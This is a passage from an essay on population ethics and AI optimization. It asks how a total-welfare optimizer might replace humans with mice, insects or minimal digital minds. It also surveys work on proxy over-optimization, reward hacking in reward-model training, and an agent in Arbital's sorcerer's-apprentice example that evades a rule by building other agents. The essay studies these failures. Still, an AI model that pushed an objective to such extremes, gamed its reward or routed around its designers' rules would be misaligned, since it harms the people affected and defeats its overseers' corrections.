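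One reader of Villalobos's post described reasoning this way. Having no feel for amounts of happiness, the reader pictured amounts of resources instead and recoiled at spreading them so thinly. But this can't be why everyone rejects the repugnant conclusion. Parfit acknowledged that Z would take far more resources than A, and still found it very hard to believe that Z would be better. To test Schmidt's explanation properly, researchers would have to tell people that Z's resources couldn't be used for anything else and see whether they still preferred A.

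### When people produce resources or cost almost nothing

So far the stock of resources has stayed the same however many people there are. In reality people also work. If an extra person adds m units to what everyone has to share, she takes only c − m from the others, and the rule becomes

u(c) = (c − m) × u′(c)

When newcomers produce as much as they consume, they take nothing from anyone else, so each one raises total welfare as long as her own life is worth living.

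This can bring back something like Z even on the logarithmic curve. A commenter on *Logarithms and Total Utilitarianism* supposes that N people share N + √N units of resources. A hundred people then have 1.1 units each and a total welfare of 9.5. A million people have 1.001 units each and a total of about 1,000. As the population grows, the total keeps rising and each person's welfare approaches zero.

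Another reader gets a similar result from friendship. Suppose people need a tiny amount of physical resources to survive, and their welfare depends on the sum of those resources and the friendship they receive. If the friendship each person gives is enough by itself to make another's life neutral, the best population is the largest one that can physically survive. The same reader expects humans to contribute little to producing food or computing power once technology, including AI, is very advanced. In that case, a fixed stock of resources might describe a powerful optimizer's situation better than an ordinary economy's.

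A larger population can also make everyone richer. Ord (2014) argues in *Overpopulation or Underpopulation?* that discussions of population growth often focus on its costs and ignore its benefits. Maskin notes that a larger population can specialize more, so output may grow faster than population until natural resources become scarce. Until then, the total view favours growth because it both adds people and improves lives.

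The calculation is also very sensitive to how many resources it takes to keep a being at zero welfare. Schmidt assumes that even a barely worthwhile life takes a non-trivial amount, since a person with no resources would starve. That assumption is safe for humans, but the square-root curve would fit a being that could have a little welfare with almost no resources. An agent that could choose among species or design new ones might look for such a being.

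### What defenders of the total view expect in practice

Huemer accepts the total view but denies that it implies we should aim for a world where people live in cramped rooms and eat gruel. He imagines a graph of average welfare against population size. Total welfare at any point on the curve is the area of the rectangle between that point and the axes, so it is highest where the rectangle is largest. If average welfare fell in a straight line from 100 in a very small population to zero at 20 billion people, the largest rectangle would be at 10 billion people with a welfare level of 50. At 19 billion people the level would be 5, and the total would be less than a fifth as large.

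Huemer thinks the most plausible curve rises at first, as people benefit from each other's ideas and from economies of scale, and falls later as resources run short. He also considers the view that growth will keep making people better off for the foreseeable future, in which case numbers and quality don't conflict. He admits that his graphs are only qualitative, but the answer depends on their shape. On the square-root curve, average welfare also falls as the population grows, but so slowly near the end that total welfare keeps rising. Huemer's conclusion is reasonable for humans because a crowded human population would reach zero welfare while people were still using a good deal of food and space. *Population Ethics*, on utilitarianism.net, treats it as an open empirical question whether the world's population is already so large that adding another person lowers total welfare.

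Torbjörn Tännsjö's defence is different, and it doesn't rule out a human Z. In *Who Cares?* (2021), he says that there should always be as many people as possible without endangering humanity's indefinite survival, and he thinks the Earth could support at least ten billion if people took the necessary environmental measures. In *Here's the Philosophy Essay Vox Found Too Upsetting to Publish*, he likewise tells readers they have a duty to have children, but not to overpopulate the planet in a way that threatens humanity's future. A total-welfare optimizer would respect that limit, since a population that destroyed its environment would prevent all the later lives. But a population can be sustainable and very poor, and Tännsjö accepts lower average happiness as long as the total goes up.

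*Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant Conclusion* suggests thinking of A as ten billion people who soon use up the Earth's resources, and of Z as people who conserve them and live poor but worthwhile lives for millions of years. Described this way, Z is more attractive. But if both populations have the same stock of resources, Z may not have the higher total welfare. On Villalobos's curve, spreading 100 units of resources over 37 lives instead of 10 raises the total, whether the people live at the same time or one after another, but spreading them over 99 lives lowers it to almost nothing.

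Tännsjö also thinks that lives in Z might be much like the lives of well-off people today, so that Z would be nothing to fear. Petersen doubts this in *On the Repugnance of the Repugnant Conclusion*. If a well-off person's life were barely worth living, any serious and lasting loss should make it not worth living. Petersen imagines someone who loses an arm, has to give up golf and tennis, and never finds anything as enjoyable, but still has a life worth living. Tännsjö answers that disabled people have often told him their lives were different after an accident but no worse. Petersen grants that many people recover in this way. But he taught philosophy to people with mental illnesses, and those he talked to said their lives had become significantly worse but were still worth living. If they were right, their earlier lives must have been well above zero.

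Tännsjö imagines being the last human, about to give way to a posthuman species whose members are more intelligent, happier and physically smaller, so they need fewer resources to live well. He thinks it would be all right for humanity to end there, because what matters is happiness, whoever has it.

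## Why the best total may come from small animals or minimal minds

Tännsjö's posthumans are smaller and happier than humans, so a total-welfare optimizer would create them instead. Other beings might produce an even higher total. The Sidgwick–Meade rule specifies how many beings of one kind an agent should create from a stock of resources. An agent that can also choose the kind has to compare humans with mice, insects and perhaps minds that run on computers, and humans may yield less welfare from the same resources.

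### Choosing the kind of being

The agent first works out, separately for each kind of being, how many resources each individual should get and how much welfare this yields per unit of resources. O'Brien calls this ratio the efficiency of welfare production. The agent then devotes all its resources to the kind with the highest ratio.

To see why it spends everything, let e₁, e₂ and so on be the efficiencies of the different kinds, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the resources that go to each. Then

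Total welfare = e₁R₁ + e₂R₂ + … + eₙRₙ

where R₁ to Rₙ add up to the fixed stock R. If one kind has an efficiency of 2 and another has an efficiency of 3, moving a unit of resources to the more efficient kind raises the total by 1. Moving the next unit also raises it by 1, and so does moving the last one. The agent has no reason to stop partway.

Mathematicians call this a corner solution. With three kinds of being, the possible divisions of the resources form a triangle. Each corner is a population of one kind, and every other point is a mixture. Because the total is linear, it is highest at a corner. A mixture can do equally well only if two or more kinds tie for the highest efficiency.

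The agent would create only the most efficient kind of being, however small its advantage. If mice were 1 percent more efficient than rats, the agent would create no rats, and a slight correction to its estimates could replace a world of mice with a world of rats. Edge instantiation is only a prediction about where the maximum of an objective will lie. With a linear total and one limited resource, simple algebra puts the maximum at an edge but doesn't determine which kind of being will be there.

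### Mice and humans

O'Brien imagines a "population engineer" who wants to maximize total welfare with limited resources, without favoring any species. The engineer considers mice because they are small and because nobody reasonably doubts that they are sentient. O'Brien uses mice only as an illustration, since he expects that some other species would be more efficient.

He begins with the pleasure of eating. Suppose a human enjoys her food 100 times as much as a mouse does. She eats about 1.8 kg a day and a mouse eats about 3 grams, so her food could feed 600 mice. Together, the mice would get six times as much pleasure from it as she would.

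For welfare as a whole, O'Brien assumes that a mouse's welfare range is a quarter of a human's. A welfare range is the distance between the worst and best experiences a being can have at a given moment. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, had estimated the ranges of several farmed species using 96 behavioural and cognitive traits as proxies. It put pigs at slightly over half the human range and chickens at a third. It had no estimate for mice, so O'Brien extrapolated. Bob Fischer, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, told O'Brien he would guess about a third for mice, but with low confidence.

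Humans live for about 80 years and mice for about two. A mouse with a quarter of a human's welfare at each moment and a fortieth of the lifespan has a 160th of a human's lifetime welfare. If a good human life has a welfare level of 100, a good mouse life has a level of 0.625.

Let one unit of resources be the food a mouse eats in its life, about 2.2 kg. A human eats 600 times as much each day and lives 40 times as long, so a human life requires 24,000 units.

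| | Welfare level | Food per life | Welfare per unit of food | Lives from 24 million units | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100 | 24,000 | 0.0042 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Mice | 0.625 | 1 | 0.625 | 24 million | 15 million |

The mice yield 150 times as much welfare as the humans from the same food. Dividing the food equally would support 500 humans and 12 million mice, for a total welfare of 7.55 million, about half the total if the mice got all of it.

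The mouse's short life doesn't affect its efficiency. A life 40 times shorter contains 40 times less welfare but also uses 40 times less food, so the factor of 150 is just 600 divided by 4. Humans would be more efficient only if a mouse had less than a 600th of a human's welfare at a typical moment.

### Problems with the figures

A welfare range is a capacity, and a being may use very little of it. A mouse with a quarter of the human range has a quarter of a human's welfare only if mice and humans are equally close to the best they can feel. If humans averaged half of their best and mice averaged a twentieth of theirs, the mice's advantage would fall from 150 to 15. The range also doesn't show where zero lies. A species might be capable of intense pain and only mild pleasure, and a frightened or hungry mouse could easily have negative welfare.

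Comparing food by weight may also overstate the mice's advantage. If a mouse's 3 grams are dry laboratory feed, they contain roughly 10 kilocalories, while a person needs 2,000 or more. The person then eats about 200 times as much as the mouse by energy, rather than 600 times as much by weight, which reduces the mice's advantage from 150 to 50.

Mice need warmth, space and someone to look after them, as well as food. O'Brien calls the cost of feeding and housing them trivial and notes that a year's food for a mouse costs about £7. If a human life still took 24,000 units, a mouse could use up to 149 units on top of its food before humans became the better choice. But humans also work, so counting only their food overstates their net use of resources. O'Brien allows for this by keeping as many humans as the mice need, until machines can do the work. His comparison is therefore more convincing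 for an agent with automated farms than for an ordinary economy.

No single correction obviously cancels a factor of 150, but several together might. Measuring food by energy reduces the factor to 50, and the lower average in the earlier example reduces it further to 5. If each mouse also needed other resources amounting to four times its food, the two species would be equal. Even then, the optimizer would create humans only if they were more efficient than every other kind of being it could create, not just mice, and humans did not evolve to turn food into happiness.

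### Small lives and nearly neutral lives

The mouse is as happy, for a mouse, as the human is for a human, but its welfare level of 0.625 is close to zero on a scale where a good human life is 100. Its level is low because its life is short and its pleasures are less intense, not because it leads a drab life in which pleasures barely outweigh pains. It has about as much welfare in two years as the human has in six months.

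By the one-species calculation, if a little more food or space made the mice much happier, the optimizer would create fewer mice and give each one more. Maximizing total welfare does not favor making their lives nearly neutral. O'Brien acknowledges in a footnote that a smaller population of happy mice might be best.

The mouse world still fits the repugnant conclusion because each mouse's welfare is so low. O'Brien thinks its average welfare would be lower than that of any human population that could realistically exist, since humans probably couldn't sustain a large population with so little welfare each. It would also lack the best things in human life, which a crowded human world might well keep, because recordings of Mozart and digital copies of Shakespeare take almost no resources. It would have few other species, because even an elephant with a good life uses resources that could produce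 more welfare in mice. O'Brien finds these losses hard to accept, but an objective with no term for them gives an optimizer no reason to prevent them.

### Why the practical defences fail for animals

Huemer defends the total view on practical grounds, arguing that the highest total would come from people with good lives, not from a crowded Z. O'Brien replies that this works only within a species. Even the happiest mouse has far less lifetime welfare than most humans, so replacing humans with mice lowers the average however well the engineer treats the mice. An engineer who accepted Huemer's reasoning would have grounds to keep the mice happy but could still replace the humans with them.

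Tännsjö points out that a human Z, with perhaps a trillion people or more, is merely imaginable. O'Brien cites a United Nations survey of 65 estimates of how many people the Earth can support. Only one was as high as a trillion, and most were between 8 and 16 billion.

For mice, it takes 1.6 trillion lives at level 0.625 to match ten billion human lives at level 100. Over the same 80 years, that is 20 billion new mice a year, fewer than half the 50 billion chickens that people slaughter annually by O'Brien's figures. The mice would eat as much as 67 million people. Fish and crustacean farms also raise animals by the hundred billion. Many farmed animals have miserable lives, so these numbers show only that enormous animal populations are possible, and an engineer would have to keep her animals in much better conditions. But a laying hen eats 30 to 50 times as much as a mouse, so mice could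 have more food and space and still cost less to keep than hens.

O'Brien also considers a defence based on control. Keeping a human population at the size the engineer wanted would mean interfering with people's decisions about having children, which would make them unhappy and violate their autonomy. Breeding mice would be much easier, and most people would see less wrong with it. He concedes that mouse world may be socially impossible, because most people don't accept the total view and would not cooperate. That obstacle offers less protection from an agent that can act without people's cooperation.

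### Insects, microbes and the rebugnant conclusion

The search could continue past mice to even smaller animals. In *The Rebugnant Conclusion* (*Ethics, Policy & Environment*, 2023), Sebo considers a choice between a small population of humans and a large population of ants. If the ants would have more pleasure in total, utilitarianism implies that people should bring about the ant population, other things being equal. Sebo calls this the rebugnant conclusion. He would rather accept it in theory than give up the parts of utilitarianism that lead to it, but he thinks utilitarians might often avoid it in practice.

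One of his reasons is tractability. Insects are easy to create, but it may be hard to give them good lives. Many small animals have huge numbers of offspring, most of which die young, so a larger population could contain more suffering than pleasure. Such a species would have negative efficiency, however little its members ate. O'Brien answers that this problem applies to wild animals, since a breeder could limit the number of offspring to what the food supply allows. Because it may also be hard to know what an insect feels, he suggests choosing small mammals instead. Sebo expects people to get better at helping small animals as they learn more about them.

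His other main reason concerns indirect effects. What happens to humanity will probably determine how many sentient beings can exist in the far future and how well they live. An agent that eventually wanted a vast population of insects might therefore do best to look after humans first. Sebo recognizes that this only replaces a surprising conclusion about the near future with a surprising one about the distant future. O'Brien adds that the argument doesn't cover every human. Some people will have no lasting effect, and helping people who eat factory-farmed meat might lower total welfare.

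Sebo also describes how a version of the repugnant conclusion could arise without an optimizer. Warmer climates tend to favour smaller animals, so climate change might produce a world with more animals and more total welfare, but less welfare on average. If the smaller animals had good lives and their total welfare outweighed that of the larger ones, climate change would be good for as long as this lasted. He stresses that this is all very uncertain, and thinks climate change could still be bad overall because it threatens humanity's long-term survival.

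With microbes, an agent also has to consider whether the beings are sentient at all. The relevant ratio is then

Expected efficiency = probability of sentience × welfare if sentient ÷ cost

Suppose a microscopic organism needs a billionth of the resources a mouse does, has a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient, and would have a thousandth of a mouse's welfare if it were. Its expected welfare per unit of resources equals the mouse's. If the chance of sentience were one in 100,000, that ratio would be ten times higher, and the optimizer would choose the organisms over mice. Sebo calls this Pascal's bugging, after Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an enormous reward that he will almost certainly not deliver. Sebo's example is the nematode, a microscopic worm with about 300 neurons.

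Creating more organisms doesn't reduce this risk if they are all alike, because either all of them are sentient or none are. An agent that chose them when the chance of sentience was one in 100,000 would almost certainly fill the world with beings that feel nothing. Sebo mentions that ignoring extremely small probabilities would avoid this result, but that means changing the usual theory of rational choice as well as the theory of value.

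### Digital minds and hedonium

Digital minds might not need most of the resources that an animal uses to grow its body and stay alive. O'Brien notes that if they could be sentient and used fewer resources than animals, his population engineer should create them instead. The engineer still wouldn't create digital humans, because an animal's brain is simpler and would probably be easier to reproduce on a computer.

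In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) imagines an AI whose final goal is pleasure and which fills the universe with "hedonium", matter arranged in the best way to generate pleasurable experience. It builds computers that run minds in states of euphoria. It leaves out every faculty that pleasure doesn't require, perhaps including memory, perception and language, so that little remains except reward circuitry. It might also simulate the circuitry only coarsely, look up the results of common computations instead of repeating them, or have many minds share most of their machinery. Each shortcut saves resources without reducing the pleasure, at least as the AI defines it.

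If that definition is wrong, the result could be worthless. Perhaps nothing can feel pleasure without some perception or memory, in which case the AI would be running computations that produce no pleasure. Shared machinery also makes it hard to count minds. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that the computer clusters behind chatbots often interweave the computations for many different replies. Even if each computation would be conscious when run alone, it isn't clear how to count them when they are interwoven. An optimizer that counted ten overlapping processes as ten minds would record ten times the welfare while using almost no extra resources.

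Even genuine hedonium might look nothing like Parfit's Z. A very simple mind that stayed in euphoria for a thousand years could have a higher lifetime welfare level than any human. The same amount of pleasure could instead be divided among 365,000 minds that each existed for a day. The two populations are equally good on the total view, so the optimizer would choose whichever took fewer resources to create and sustain. If starting each mind took a lot of resources, that would favour a few very long lives, as childhood did for humans. *Better Futures*, from Forethought, a research organization that studies the long-term effects of AI, also notes that digital beings might be very short-lived. It argues that, on the total view, the ideal use of fixed resources might be to support vast numbers of beings with comparatively low welfare, in which case a future with a few excellent lives might miss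 almost all of the possible value.

Which mind produces welfare with the fewest resources also depends on what welfare is. Hedonism counts only pleasure and pain, which favours hedonium. If welfare is getting what one wants, an even simpler mind might be enough. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest designing minds whose preferences are very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. Some theories of welfare don't count such preferences. Shulman and Bostrom think designers could meet most restrictions of this kind by giving digital minds rewarding relationships and achievements in virtual reality, but these minds would be larger and would presumably need more resources.

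*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that derives well-being from resources with superhuman efficiency. Digital minds might qualify because they could need far fewer resources than a human body, think thousands of times faster, and enjoy pleasures that never fade through boredom. They would also be easy to copy. The post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that ease of copying makes a population large without making any individual better at using resources. This distinction matters when people ask what each digital mind deserves, but it hardly matters for a total-welfare optimizer, because easy copying reduces the resources needed for each additional life.

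Recent forecasts of digital minds concern what people are likely to build, which could be very different from what an optimizer would choose. In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates that there could be hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, and that the most common kinds will probably be virtual friends, personal assistants and game characters. He identifies digital minds by observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence. Reward circuitry with no memory or language would have hardly any of these traits. People buy virtual friends for the faculties that Bostrom's AI would remove to save resources.

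Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*. The experts' median estimate was a 90 percent chance that computers could in principle have subjective experience. Their median forecasts suggested that within five years of the first digital mind, digital minds together could have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans. But the survey offers little evidence about minimal minds, because Caviola and Saad told participants to consider only minds with at least roughly a typical human's capacity. They did this because people disagree so much about large populations of lesser minds.

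### What would favour large minds

Whether small minds are more efficient depends on how welfare grows with the resources a mind uses. Suppose a mind that uses c units of resources has a welfare of c^a, with a positive. Its welfare per unit is then c^(a−1). The highest total therefore comes from vast numbers of tiny minds if a is less than 1, and from a few giant ones if a is greater than 1. Shulman and Bostrom describe the same two possibilities, and they think it would be a rather suspicious coincidence if the best size turned out to be human.

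By O'Brien's figures, a human eats 600 times as much as a mouse at any given time but has only four times the welfare. This implies that a is about 0.22, since 600^0.22 is about 4. Two species are far too few to establish a general law, and nobody knows whether such a law would hold for computers.

A fixed cost for each mind can make a medium size best. Suppose every mind needs f units before it has any welfare, perhaps for a body or for basic processes that all minds require. Its efficiency is then

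c^a ÷ (f + c)

where c is now what the agent spends beyond the fixed cost. When a is less than 1, this is highest at c = a × f / (1 − a). If a is 0.5, the agent should spend as much on enlarging a mind as on the fixed cost. If a is 0.9, it should spend nine times as much. So the best mind can be neither tiny nor gigantic, even without a special threshold at human size. But there is still no reason for it to be human-sized, and sharing machinery between minds, as Bostrom's AI might do, would reduce the fixed cost and make smaller minds better again.

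Someone might instead argue that humans have better kinds of welfare. O'Brien considers the view that philosophy, excellent music and other higher pleasures contribute vastly more to welfare than eating or playing does. They needn't be infinitely better, but in the example a human life would have to be worth more than 15,000, instead of 100, to yield more welfare per unit of food than a mouse life. If simple pleasures still accounted for 100 of that, higher pleasures would have to make up over 99 percent of the welfare in a human life. That is hard to believe of most people's lives, but perhaps easier if the engineer could choose how everyone spent their time.

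If it were true, the result would be what O'Brien calls human world. The engineer would create as many humans as could live this way, and would replace wilderness with space for them. She would also end animal farming, because growing plants for people to eat uses fewer resources. O'Brien finds this world more appealing than mouse world, but it is also a corner solution, with hardly any animals of other species.

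Higher pleasures may not favour humans for long. Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could surpass humans in knowledge, achievement and friendship as well as in pleasure. An optimizer that valued these goods highly would then have the same reason to replace humans with large digital minds as it would to replace mice. Most of Caviola and Saad's participants doubted that minds with more than a thousand times human welfare capacity would contribute much to total welfare within ten years of the first digital mind, but this forecast doesn't cover which minds would eventually be most efficient.

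### When the best population is a mixture

The corner solution assumes that all kinds of beings compete for the same resource and that each kind's efficiency stays constant as its numbers grow. If either assumption is false, the optimizer may create more than one kind.

For instance, suppose mice need human carers, and one human can look after 100,000 mice in her lifetime. With 24 million units of food, the best population is about 194 humans and 19.4 million mice, with a total welfare of about 12.1 million. The optimizer includes the humans for their work, since they get nearly a fifth of the food but their own welfare is less than 0.2 percent of the total. If machines could do the work without using any food, the best population would again be 24 million mice.

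Different species can also use different resources. Oysters eat plankton, which mice on land cannot use, so adding oysters needn't reduce the number of mice. Some insects could live on the mice's waste. The optimizer would then select the species that produces the most welfare from each resource, and the result might include several species. None of them need be human, because people eat much the same food as mice and take up a lot of space.

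Diminishing returns can produce a mixture too. The first mice might live on the best land and later ones on worse land, so that each extra unit of food produced less welfare. The optimizer would then divide its resources so that the last unit spent on each kind produced the same amount of welfare. The less efficient kind might still get very little. Suppose the total welfare of each species rises with the square root of the food it gets, and mice produce 150 times as much as humans from any given amount. The best division gives humans 1/22,501 of the food. If there are 24 million units, humans get about 1,067, which isn't enough for a single human life.

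An objective that valued variety for its own sake would lead to a different result. In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill (2026) proposes a theory, developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which each additional similar life adds less value. It responds to what he calls the monoculture problem. According to the full paper, most theories imply that, with a fixed stock of resources, nothing is better than a population of exact copies of a small number of beings. This is the corner solution with individual designs in place of species. If one mouse had the most efficient life, a total-welfare optimizer would copy that mouse. In his replies to comments, MacAskill accepts that many people simply think a homogeneous future would be best, and that his view probably won't persuade them.

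Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise that doesn't require a new theory of value. Digital super-beneficiaries would get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans would get 0.01 percent. Measured by total welfare, this would be about 99.99 percent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Since advanced technology could make total resources enormous, humans might still be much richer than today. A person who was unsure about the total view, or who wanted to avoid a conflict, could easily accept those terms. A total-welfare optimizer would accept them only if keeping humans helped it produce more welfare elsewhere, because otherwise the 0.01 percent loss makes the compromise worse than the best option.

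## Why stronger optimization makes the extreme outcome more likely

Governments often say they want to improve people's overall well-being, but nobody expects them to replace the population with mice. Governments have a limited range of options and compare only a few of them. A more capable agent with the same aim would have more options, compare more of them, and be more likely to choose an extreme one.

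### More options and a wider search

In a hypothetical world of 10 billion people at welfare level 50 and 50 billion farmed chickens at level −0.1, an ordinary planner can fund clinics that raise every person's level by 1, or farm reforms that raise every chicken's level to zero. A planner who could redesign the whole population could also give all the people's food to mice, which by O'Brien's figures would support 240 trillion of them, or keep only a million people and give them excellent lives.

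| Option | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 495 billion | 8.25 |
| Farm reforms | 500 billion | 8.33 |
| Clinics | 505 billion | 8.42 |
| Mice only | 150 trillion | 0.625 |
| A million people | 100 million | 100 |

The ordinary planner chooses the clinics whether she cares about total or average welfare, because her options don't change how many beings there are. The planner with all five options chooses the mice if she wants the highest total and the million people if she wants the highest average. Someone who had only watched her fund clinics couldn't predict which she would choose.

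Arbital calls this the context change problem. An agent that values smiles seems to work as intended as long as making people happy is its only way to get smiles. Problems start when it can make tiny smiley faces instead.

A weak search will probably miss an extreme option even when one is available. Suppose that one in a million plans leads to a world of mice, and that these plans have the highest total welfare. An agent that examines 1,000 plans at random and picks the best has about a 0.1 percent chance of ending up with mice. If it examines a million plans, the chance is 63 percent, and if it examines ten million, the chance is over 99.99 percent.

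Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a more general result about agents that maximize a fixed proxy for scoring outcomes because the designer's preferences are too complex to write down. They consider situations in which the current world is far better for the designer than most possible outcomes. A robot that acts at random will probably fall over and leave the world as it was. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a randomly chosen objective will rearrange everything, and the result is likely to be catastrophic. Including some information about the designer's preferences in the proxy is not enough to prevent this, because a sufficiently capable agent would need an impractically large amount. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes.

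This result applies to total welfare only if the objective's author cares about a great deal besides total welfare.

### What happens to goods the objective leaves out

Stuart Russell points out that optimizers tend to push unconstrained features to extremes, which helps predict what they will give up. For example, Arbital suggests that an agent that maximized human safety would reduce human freedom to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a version of Russell's point in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*.

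In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Every attribute has a minimum, and all compete for limited resources. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some attributes, and the robot raises its score as far as resources allow. If the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute slightly, use the freed resources to increase an included one, and get a higher score.

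Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The value of a state is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a value of 20. Suppose the objective includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. The system then ends up with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a value of about 14.1. In the runs that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot, the value eventually falls below its starting level, whichever two attributes the objective includes.

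"Consequences of Misaligned AI" (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) notes that an attribute can reach its minimum without making the final state bad. It also proves conditions under which optimizing an incomplete objective is certain to make the outcome arbitrarily bad. Loosely, the conditions are that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low.

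O'Brien's mouse world lacks wild animals, species diversity and the higher pleasures. Total welfare has no term for wilderness, and forests take up land that could grow food for mice, so the theorem implies that the optimizer leaves no forests. Species that compete with mice disappear for the same reason, though species that use other resources, such as oysters, may survive. Higher pleasures do count toward welfare, so the optimizer eliminates them only if mice produce more welfare from the same resources.

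How much this matters depends on how much the author values wilderness. Suppose there are 100 units of land, each of which produces one unit of welfare if mice live on it, and the author values x units of wilderness as much as k × √x units of welfare. A total-welfare optimizer leaves no wilderness, whatever k is. If k is 1, the author would have kept only a quarter of a unit, and she loses about a quarter of a percent of the value she could have had. If k is 10, she would have kept 25 units, and she loses 20 percent.

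### Why patches tend to produce new extremes

Adding a rule against the mouse world may not help, and Arbital uses the sorcerer's apprentice to explain why. Someone tells an agent to fill a cauldron, and it floods the workplace because its score rises with the amount of water. When it is forbidden to move more than 50 kilograms, it builds other agents that flood the workplace instead. Even if its score is changed to 1 when the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise, the agent keeps refilling the cauldron, because this raises the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent.

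Similar things could happen when the author adds rules to a total-welfare objective. Suppose she requires at least 1 percent of the food to go to humans. If there are 24 million units of food, the optimizer gives humans exactly 240,000, which is enough for ten people, and creates 23.76 million mice. If she requires a thousand species, it adds 999 tiny populations of whatever needs the fewest resources. If she counts only human welfare, it creates the smallest and least resource-intensive beings that meet her definition of a human. The optimizer is still maximizing the total, so it uses as few resources as possible to comply with each rule.

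Mixing objectives can fail too. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) points out that weights on total and average welfare that seem sensible for the present population might stop making any difference if technology allowed a much larger one. For example, suppose the score is total welfare plus 10 billion times average welfare. The two parts are equal in a world of 10 billion people, but the average contributes only about 0.004 percent of the score in the world of 240 trillion mice.

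Arbital acknowledges that the claim that simple patches will keep failing is a hypothesis. It would be wrong if a few corrections were usually enough to make the best option one that the author wanted, even as the agent gained new options. Even the rule about food works to some extent, since ten people exist who otherwise wouldn't. If the rule required half the food to go to humans, there would be 500 people, and an author who mainly wanted humanity to survive might be satisfied.

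Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two other remedies work in their model. In the first, the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so any increase in its score is a real improvement. In the second, the person keeps updating the objective to include whatever she currently cares about most. This guarantees improvement as long as the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough and doesn't interfere with the updates. Both remedies are harder in practice, because someone has to work out what the robot should leave alone, and a person updating the objective has to notice what is disappearing before it is gone.

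Whether more optimization does harm also depends on the kind of error in the score. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a score as the true value of an option plus an error. Choosing the highest scores remains useful if extremely good options are more common than extremely large errors, but further optimization becomes useless or harmful if the large errors are more common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that an error that is the same for every option does no damage, because the score still ranks the options correctly. The error in total welfare is probably more harmful. In the example of the 100 units of land, the plans with the most mice also have the least wilderness, so the error is largest where the score is highest.

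### Measurements of over-optimized proxies

Developers often train language models using a reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues examined what happens when training optimizes this proxy for human ratings too strongly. They replaced human judges with a second, fixed reward model so that they could measure the "true" reward throughout training. The true reward rose as the language model moved away from its starting point, then fell.

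*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes similar declines with methods that don't train a separate reward model. It also reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem, but the gains shrink with each round.

An experiment in *Better Call Reward* (2026) comes closer to edge instantiation. The researchers trained a legal reasoning model with a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The model ended up at a boundary of the set-up, the limit on output length. Measured by the true reward, the extra optimization was useless but not harmful.

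These experiments, run on systems much weaker than the optimizer imagined here, support the general mechanism. They provide no evidence about which population has the highest total welfare.

### What language models choose and say

Current language models do not explicitly maximize welfare. No published study seems to have tested whether they would choose Parfit's A or Z, so the closest evidence is about how they value different numbers of lives and animal welfare.

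*Utility Engineering* (2025) had models compare outcomes such as different numbers of lives in different countries, then fitted curves on which value rises with the logarithm of the number. On such a curve, going from a million lives to ten million adds no more value than going from one to ten, whereas on the total view it adds a million times as much. But the paper chose the logarithmic form, so this is weak evidence that the models reject the total view. GPT-4o departed from that view more clearly by valuing lives in the United States less than lives in China, and lives in China less than lives in Pakistan.

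*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) found that most models strongly endorse impartial concern for everyone's good but strongly reject harming some people for the greater good. A total-welfare optimizer would accept both.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, asked seven models which of two sinking boats to save. In some dilemmas, one boat held a single human and the other held 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. The models chose one human over several animals more often than people did in earlier studies. Leaving aside effects on anyone else, a total-welfare optimizer would save 100 pigs unless each had less than a hundredth of the human's remaining welfare. The models may have been responding to mental capacity rather than species, since they showed no preference for humans when capacities were equal.

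The same researchers gave 17 models from 2023 to 2025 a set of 1,003 statements expressing speciesist attitudes, such as enthusiasm for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models correctly classified 86 percent of the statements as speciesist but classified only 34 percent as morally wrong. Their answers therefore seem closer to ordinary Western attitudes than to those of O'Brien's population engineer.

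A model's written answers may not predict its actions. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) points out that earlier tests of attitudes to animals measured only written answers, not whether models act on those attitudes when they have tools. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for a link between preferences and effort. They had seven models choose between outcomes, including different numbers of lives saved across species and nationalities. The choices were consistent enough for a fitted ranking to predict 94 percent of those held back for testing.

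They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told them what a sponsor would fund if they won. Other language models judged the results without knowing what the sponsor would fund. Work done for an outcome the model had ranked highly won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to improve, since urging them to do well produced the better work 77 percent of the time. The models also did worse when winning would fund something harmful.

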